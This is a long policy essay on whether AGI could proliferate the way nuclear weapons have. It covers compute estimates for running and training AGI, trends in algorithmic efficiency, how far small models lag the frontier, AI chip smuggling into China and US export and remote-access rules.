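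How much each cause matters depends on who wants the bomb. Japan and Germany could overcome any shortage of material or skill, so political choice explains almost all of their restraint. Libya had the money but lacked the organisation to build a bomb. For a terrorist group, fissile material is probably the decisive obstacle, because the group could hardly build and hide an industry to produce it. Selden, one of the three Livermore physicists, said decades later that a terrorist group with great technical skill and a lot of resources could certainly make a weapon. Guarding existing stocks of material therefore does more to stop terrorists than to stop states.

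The other barriers have also made it easier to persuade governments not to build nuclear weapons. A weapons programme usually takes years, which gives other governments time to offer protection or threaten sanctions. It would be much harder to dissuade a government that could finish a bomb in a few days.

Diplomats who wanted similar restraint over AGI would face two further problems. Companies earn money from AI long before it becomes AGI, whereas a country that gives up the bomb loses almost nothing it could sell. Nuclear diplomacy has also had to persuade fewer than 200 governments, but if AGI needed only ordinary computers, people outside government could build it even if every government agreed not to.

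### The treaty in 2026 and the search for secret programmes

The diplomatic side of the system is in poor condition. The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal. American and Israeli attacks have neither destroyed Iran's nuclear programme nor forced Tehran to give it up in negotiations.

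Much of this concerns countries that already have the bomb. The NPT remains in force, and no new country has tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in 2006. But if restraint depends largely on motives, the bad news about existing arsenals also affects whether weapons spread. An ally that stops trusting American protection has a stronger reason to want its own bomb, and the attacks on Iran may persuade some governments that only a finished weapon would keep them safe.

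Allison and Herzog are concerned that AI could help a government hide a weapons programme. In their model, they score how well a country can conceal a programme and how well outsiders can detect it. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20. AI and other commercial technologies raise the concealment score smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, which represents the physical limits on producing material. The detection score rises in jumps, because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

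The model assumes ten capable states, each with a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme. That makes 0.05 attempts a year. While detection is well ahead, outsiders catch nearly every attempt. Soon after concealment overtakes it, their chance of catching one falls to an assumed minimum of 10%. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is therefore close to:

- 0.05 × 0.9 × (10 − the year in which concealment overtakes detection)

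The year of overtaking depends on how fast concealment improves:

| Concealment at first doubles every | Overtakes detection in year | Expected undetected attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 33% |

Allison and Herzog then add a large, early investment in detection. This removes almost all the risk at the slowest pace and halves it at the middle one. At the fastest pace, it only reduces the expected number of undetected programmes from 0.40 to 0.39, because concealment still overtakes detection in the second year. If easier concealment also leads more countries to try, the chance of at least one undetected programme at the fastest pace rises to 76% without the investment.

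They describe the model as a way to organise the problem, not a forecast, and its results depend almost entirely on the assumed speeds. The seven-month figure comes from the recent doubling time of some general AI capabilities. Nobody has measured how quickly AI improves a government's ability to hide centrifuges, and that improvement could be far slower.

Montgomery expects new technology to have little net effect. AI might help engineers develop centrifuge parts, he says, but it might also help analysts find where they are made. Governments have often struggled to fit new tools into complicated weapons programmes, and other countries have usually tightened their controls after a new route to the bomb was discovered. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because so many people already use it at work and it could supply some of the tacit knowledge that people in earlier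 programmes had to learn by trial and error.

If they are right, AI will mostly lower the skill barrier. A government would still have to produce the fissile material somewhere, and Montgomery notes that a building full of centrifuges gives off heat. That heat probably helped analysts find a secret North Korean enrichment site at Kangson.

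## How much computing AGI would need, and how fast that amount falls

There is no agreed figure for how much compute AGI would need, comparable to the IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Most estimates of the compute needed to run an AGI start from the human brain. Most estimates of the compute needed to develop one start from language models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### Running a finished AGI

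*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had suggested some of the arguments.

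His main method counts events in the brain. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

- synapses in the brain: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵
- spikes through each synapse: 0.1 to 1 per second
- operations needed to reproduce what one spike does at one synapse: 1 to 100

The low figures give 10¹³ operations per second and the high ones 10¹⁷. The third number is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much of a neuron's biology matters for thinking. If a synapse just passes on a stronger or weaker signal, one or two operations are enough.

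Carlsmith compared this range with other methods. One starts with a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scales up the computing that software needs to cover the whole brain. He gives this method less weight, partly because it is unclear what that part of the brain is doing. Another uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations per second.

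Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, though an AGI that works differently from a brain might need far less. His estimate assumes that somebody has already written or trained the right software, and that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's figures and reduces them. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a card that performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, could run an AGI at human speed. He uses "AGI" to mean a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people have known the method for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

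Byrnes takes the low end of Carlsmith's range for spikes and allows one operation for each, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations per second. He argues that the true figure is probably much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithms would not have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes later added the example of a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3,000-megahertz PC, while rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

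These examples make some saving plausible, but they involve devices that people fully understood. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100.

The card also has to hold the AGI's knowledge and read it quickly. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read in full 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes still kept his 75% estimate. People seem to use only a small part of what they know in any one thought, which supports his estimate.

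Some readers of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* thought the memory problem was far worse. One argued that a model with a separate value for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes from memory every second. An RTX 4090 can read 10¹², so the model would need about 100 of them. Another reader, an AI chip engineer, calculated that 17 data-centre GPUs could do the arithmetic but holding all the values would take about 960, at a total cost of perhaps $50 million.

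Byrnes replies that both readers assume a program would copy the brain synapse by synapse. He suspects that many synapses do the work of one connection in a well-designed program. The disagreement is about whether the brain's number of synapses helps make people intelligent or compensates for slow, noisy cells. Nobody can settle that without knowing how the brain's algorithm works, so it seems better to treat one card as the optimistic end of the range than as the middle.

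Byrnes says that if his estimate is off by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed some important principle the brain uses and made up for it with more chips. This is roughly what he thinks AI companies are doing with language models now.

Yudkowsky's figure is much lower. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he says he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually get AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. Such a machine performed something like 10⁸ operations per second, about a millionth of what a modern gaming card does. He meant this as the limit of human ingenuity, which he thought people might take a hundred or a thousand years to approach. He also said that a superintelligence could probably get AGI to run on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. One objection to the 286 claim is that processing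 live video takes a few operations per pixel per frame, which is more than that chip can do.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus went the other way. In early 2023 their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for an AGI five years after the first one appeared. Converted into gaming cards that each do 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Gaming cards |
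|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 1995 home computer | about 10⁸ | one millionth |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ or less | 1 or less |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.1 to 1,000 |
| Metaculus median, 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,000 |

Three thousand gaming cards are too many for a house but very few by industry standards. Amazon's New Carlisle site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. So it seems fairly plausible that a small company could run a finished AGI on commodity hardware, at least after people have had time to make the software efficient. But the first AGI could be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster.

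### Developing one

One rough way to estimate the computing needed to train an AGI is to count the operations a brain performs while a person grows up. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 20 years of growing up take about 6 × 10²³ operations, or about a thirtieth of what GPT-4's training took. GPT-4 still isn't an AGI, so either the brain learns much more efficiently or evolution did much of the learning beforehand.

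By the same calculation, if running an AGI at human speed takes a whole gaming card, and the AGI learns no more efficiently than a child, training it on that card will take 20 years. If running it takes only a hundredth of the card, training will take about ten weeks. Byrnes's claim about training on one gaming card therefore depends heavily on the factor of 100, which he doesn't defend.

Byrnes points out that today's models use far more compute to learn, relative to what they use to work, than the brain does. A person's brain uses about 20 times as much compute in growing up to be a competent 20-year-old engineer as it then uses in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that this ratio might be several hundred million for AI. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap and mostly attributes it to different algorithms. One explanation he mentions is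 that the brain is so large that it would ideally learn for millions of years, but people don't live that long.

For actual models, the best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates training compute from model size, quantity of data, hardware and cost. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Its largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

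If that growth had continued for a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders' guesses for some of the biggest models of 2026 are a little above 10²⁷, but the companies rarely publish the information needed to check them. Even estimates for older models can be uncertain. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but labels the figure speculative. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and is based on little more than comments from Anthropic that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

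A single training run also uses only part of a developer's compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, reports that the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a long run. xAI may have run too few of these experiments. Grok 4 used more training data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some people suspect that it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

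### GPT-4 on gaming cards

Suppose someone wanted to repeat GPT-4's training with cards from a shop, and each card sustained 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. One card would need:

- 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 6,300 years

With 10,000 cards the run would take about eight months. At $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost $25 million, which a rich individual could afford but a hobbyist could not.

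Eight cards, which might fit in a spare room, can do about 2.5 × 10²² operations in a year. To train a model as good as GPT-4 in that time, their owner would need methods that used about 800 times less compute than OpenAI did. How long that takes depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. If the compute needed falls by a factor g every year, the wait is:

- years = log(800) ÷ log(g)

The table gives the wait at four rates, with the same calculation for Grok 4, which needs a fall of about 20,000-fold.

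| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait for GPT-4's level | Wait for Grok 4's level |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.1 years | 9.0 years |
| 6-fold | 3.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 16-fold | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |

If card speeds doubled every two years and algorithms brought a threefold gain each year, a small developer could reach GPT-4's level after 4.6 years instead of 6.1. Raising the target from GPT-4 to Grok 4 multiplies the compute needed by 25, which adds three years at the slowest rate of progress and less than one at the fastest. So if AGI needs 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, that may delay a small developer by less than people expect, provided that the gains continue.

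The calculation leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make the task look easier than it is. One is memory. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion weights, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, for the weight itself and various running totals. A model of GPT-4's size would need about 29 terabytes, the combined memory of about 900 of the largest gaming cards. Eight such cards have room to train a model with about 16 billion weights, so their owner would need a method that made a far smaller model as good as GPT-4.

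The cards also have to exchange results constantly. Gaming cards do this more slowly than data-centre chips, and cards in thousands of homes would have to do it over the internet. Counting operations per second can be misleading even for data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that also rates chips on memory and on communication between them. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

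The developer with eight cards also gets only one attempt, and has no compute left over for the experiments that the big companies run first. If a year-long run fails in month ten, the developer loses ten months.

The biggest omission is that GPT-4 is not an AGI. The example gives the date when someone could produce a 2023 chatbot in a spare room. Nobody knows whether an AGI would need 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, a million times as much, or, if Byrnes is right about the brain, much less.

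### Why estimates of progress run from 3-fold to 60-fold

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute an old and a new training method need to reach the same performance. The ratio between the two amounts is the new method's "compute-equivalent gain". If the new method needs a tenth as much compute as the old one, its gain is 10.

Early measurements used image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of historical language models and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They put the rate at 2.83-fold a year, the source of the common figure of "about three", though 22,000-fold over a full 11 years is closer to 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the total may be about ten times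 too high, because better methods tended to arrive together with more compute and Ho and colleagues may have confused the effects of the two.

These studies of language models mostly judge a model by how well it predicts text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use test scores instead. A single test is little help over several years, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. So they placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using this formula:

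- score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 known scores. Models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

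On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, and GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released 16 months later, scores 1.66. Such comparisons, combined with estimates of training compute, show how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues found faster progress than earlier studies did, though they describe their results as broadly consistent with those studies. Treating capability as a single number is a serious simplification. Claude models, for instance, do better on a programming test than the formula predicts and worse on one that involves images.

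The highest figure comes from a researcher at MIRI, who estimated that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability might fall about 60-fold a year. Much of the difference between 3 and 60 comes from what is being counted. A later model can match an earlier one's test scores because its developer used a better training method, but also because it reasons for longer before it answers, which shifts computing from training to inference. Ho and Berg estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, but it made answers much more expensive.

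Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which saves a lot of compute but only works once somebody has trained the larger model. They can also tune a model to do well on popular tests. At a rate of 60-fold, our eight cards could have produced a model at GPT-4's level by the end of 2024. That is hard to believe for a developer starting from scratch, but the rate is more plausible as an estimate of how little compute it takes to imitate a leading developer's model.

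Prices are a poor substitute for these measurements because they also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls about 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and Epoch AI gives a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Both estimates are for using a model, not training one.

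### Whether small developers get the same gains

The calculation for eight cards assumes that a gain measured on large training runs also applies to small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important advances.

The researchers first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring its parts. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but combining the improvements in one model produced a gain of only 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

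Gundlach and colleagues then looked for improvements that matter more as models grow. Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary. The transformer, which replaced it, can look back at all the earlier words directly. They trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to a typical notable model of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold gain.

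A change in how developers divided their compute multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Until 2022, many followed a rule that put too much of any increase into bigger models and too little into more data, which wasted more compute as budgets grew. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. The two changes whose effects depend on scale account for 88% of that total in logarithmic terms.

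Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have. They say the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have been only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give from better hardware.

This is less discouraging for someone with eight gaming cards, who is not a small developer by the standard of this study. A single card does 10¹⁶ operations in under two minutes, and eight cards can do 1.3 × 10²² in about six months. The saving also depends on the target. By the definition of f, someone who wants to match what an LSTM would have achieved with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gets the full 3,360-fold saving, and one gaming card could do the job in about 11 hours instead of four years.

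The timing of the gains is a bigger problem for the calculation, because most of them came from two changes that developers had already made before GPT-4's release. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Successive models improve by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, simply because they keep getting bigger, but the same models show a single improvement of about twofold and no further gain when compared with an ordinary transformer. The threefold rate describes a period that began with LSTMs, and GPT-4 may not be followed by another advance as large as the transformer.

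The study has limits, which its authors list. Their largest transformer had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. Someone might find better settings for large LSTMs, which would shrink the gap. The study did not test improvements in training data, and Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that recent progress in this kind of training comes mostly from data. The analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

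*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the main result and uses a simple formula to illustrate an extreme case. Let T be a developer's training compute and A the quality of the available algorithms:

- capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A rises from 10 to 1,000. A developer with T = 10 had a capability of 10 × 10 = 100 and still has 100, because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. A developer with T = 1,000 goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000. If AI progress worked like this, even a much better algorithm would not help someone with only eight cards.

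But the same paper suggests another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. A cap on the size of training runs might then redirect the search towards methods that work well at small scale, though nobody knows how many exist. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress instead, partly because an important idea may look unimpressive until someone tries it on a large model. Both effects could occur, and there is no evidence yet of which is stronger, because the leading developers have never had to work with a fixed amount of compute.

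### From the frontier to a single card

Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with the best open-weight models small enough to run on one gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. Across three sets of test results and a ranking based on users' preferences, the small models performed as well as the best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. That lag is towards the short end of the 5 to 22 months Epoch AI had earlier estimated for open-weight models of all sizes.

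On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, small models have matched or nearly matched the scores of earlier leading models within a year. GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion weights, scored 33% ten months later. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from the Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

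The data end in August 2025. Epoch AI repeated the finding in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, describing the lag as "a year or less", but has apparently not published a newer measurement. According to AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted at a 2026 conference that one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, then among the largest open models, in about 18 months. He called this prediction conservative. If it is about right, the lag behind the best closed models has grown, since GLM 5.2 was already behind them.

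Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Since September 2024 the best score on its general index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. These figures imply that a one-year lag now means a larger gap in ability than it did when progress was slower.

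This measurement supports the claim that capable AI can run on ordinary hardware, but it is much weaker support for the claim that anyone can develop it on such hardware. Nearly all the small models on Epoch AI's list come from companies such as Alibaba, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which train them on data-centre chips. Two of the better ones in early 2025, both with "Distill" in their names, were existing small models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its much larger R1. If the large companies stopped, better models for gaming cards would probably appear much more slowly.

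### The largest developers gain too

Efficiency gains that let eight cards do more also let a big data centre do more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of these gains. The access effect is that more people can afford any given capability, and the performance effect is that everyone can get more from the same budget. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

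The difference in budgets is also growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. In the slowest row of the table, eight cards reach GPT-4's level after 6.1 years. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year over that time, they would use about 18,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did, and they would benefit from the same improved algorithms. Nobody may be able to pay for that much compute, in which case the gap would grow more slowly.

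Small developers may still catch up in the very long run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that as hardware and algorithms improve for everyone, cheap models eventually approach frontier performance. Scaling laws suggest that this happens because each further tenfold increase in compute removes less error than the one before, so a big lead in compute becomes a small lead in performance, though even a small lead could decide a conflict. According to the paper, Gundlach and colleagues' result doesn't change this conclusion. Catching up would take longer if the leading companies kept their best methods and data secret, but the conclusion holds as long as some progress is shared.

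How reassuring the frontier's lead is depends on the danger. If the fear is that one state or company will dominate the others, relative ability matters, and ordinary computers pose little threat to whoever owns the largest data centres. The risk of an engineered pathogen, as in Goertzel's example, depends on an AI's absolute ability, because a weaker AI can still be dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere.

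Like Sastry and colleagues, Pilz, Heim and Brown see the delay as time to prepare, since the large developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first. Byrnes doubts that they would use the time well. He points out that the world's many clever people and powerful institutions have not managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He thinks the owners of the most powerful AGIs might also fail, because they might not agree on what to do, defence might be harder than attack, or they might not try.

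## Whether chips can be tracked and withheld

If AGI needs more computing power than a few gaming cards can supply, governments still have to find the chips and keep them from people they don't trust. The United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China since October 2022, which is the closest thing to a test of whether chips can be controlled like enriched uranium. It is a hard test because China is far richer and more capable than any terrorist group. It is also an incomplete one, because the US controls lack most of the registers, seals and inspections that nuclear controls depend on.

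### Counting uranium and counting chips

Nuclear inspectors check a facility's books with a simple sum:

- material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If the material comes in sealed items, such as fuel rods, the amount unaccounted for should be zero. A plant that handles liquids and powders almost never gets zero, because its measurements have errors. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its books could be wrong by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also take dust samples, which can reveal undeclared work.

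Chips should be easier to count because each is a separate object that can carry its own serial number. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and expects that governments could soon set up a register to track each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Officials would know where to start, because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023.

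AI chips become hard to track once they leave the factory. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s. Nearly all AI chips go to civilian customers, and a smuggled chip can be kept in any server room, where radiation detectors can't find it.

A register that began with new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI computing power. Uranium enriched in 1960 is as good for a bomb today as it was then, but old chips soon make up a small share of total computing power. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the chips that exist now would make up about 16% of the total in two years and less than 3% in four, although they could still train anything they can train today.

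Inspectors can also find chips by their electricity use, but mainly in big clusters. Ansari considers power monitoring usable now for coarse detection, but warns that inspectors can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by reading a meter. Nobody has published an estimate of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 150 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building might use.

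### What smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI expects the real total to be higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

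The width of that range matters as much as the median. By the earlier calculation, about 21,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, so the gap between the low and high estimates is enough chips for about 60 such runs at once. For highly enriched uranium, an error of 60 bombs' worth would be 1.5 tonnes, and no inspector would consider that material under control. However, nobody knows that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous, and Epoch AI had to work from scattered public evidence, whereas nuclear inspectors can demand a facility's records.

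An earlier, even less certain estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of around 140,000. Its researchers also looked at sellers' listings of supposedly smuggled goods. Server listings that gave the seller's stock offered about 1,200 controlled GPUs on average. The researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable, but a dealer who really had that many GPUs could equip a small AI laboratory in one sale.

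Court cases show how the smuggling works. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over a scheme in which, they allege, buyers acquired about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. According to The Washington Times (2026), people in the scheme repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China with false shipping documents. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in November prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would contain about 7,300 GPUs if each held the usual eight. The Trump administration counts 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations.

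The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of being a Chinese agent.

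Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department's monitoring systems flagged Megaspeed in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and American agents visited Megaspeed the following month with Singaporean police. The government has announced no charges against the company. A check that takes many months is slow by nuclear standards. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use in a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

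Customs records offer an easier check, because the importing and exporting countries should report the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with smuggling, but the gap doesn't prove it, because customs officers can also misclassify legal cargo.

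Still, the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is slightly less than the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. On that estimate, smugglers took years to supply all their Chinese customers combined with about as much computing power as one American company has in one place. A country trying to build the world's largest cluster would struggle to get enough chips this way, but a terrorist group that wanted only a thousand might get them quite easily.

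### Renting what one cannot buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them, by renting them in a Southeast Asian data centre and sending its work there over the internet. This was possible because the export controls covered only shipments. Nuclear export controls do not have this gap, because uranium cannot be used remotely.

A new American rule that took effect on 19 November requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop people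 from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.)

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for an H100 means its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the 16 bits of each number it handles:

- 990 × 16 = 15,840 units per H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

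The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, about 750. A customer running 758 H100s at 30% of their peak speed could do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in six months and would need 2.8 years to repeat GPT-4's training. The servers would draw about a megawatt, and Epoch AI usually looks for data centres that draw at least 100 megawatts.

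The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that share work. It also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Exporters must ask for evidence that a data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal as a warning sign. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had called for similar checks, arguing that without them Washington cannot know how China uses American computing power.

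The US now requires licences to export advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for buyers headquartered in the US, under which exporters must report the deals instead of getting a licence. Malaysia also plans to make its data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would be a small step towards keeping proper records of chips.

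The rule is too new to have a track record. A determined customer could evade it by setting up a shell company or by splitting its rentals among providers that don't know they share a customer. Chinese companies were already trying to reserve overseas capacity before the rule was introduced, according to The Tech Portal.

### H200 sales and Chinese-made chips

The United States sells China some advanced chips. Washington licenses sales of the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that there was a "paucity" of Chinese orders, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind".

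He gave no figure for the orders, and his explanation may be incomplete, because a company that could rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Malaysia had little reason to buy H200s. If orders rise now that renting is harder, that will suggest renting was part of the reason they were low. If they stay low, Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency probably matters more.

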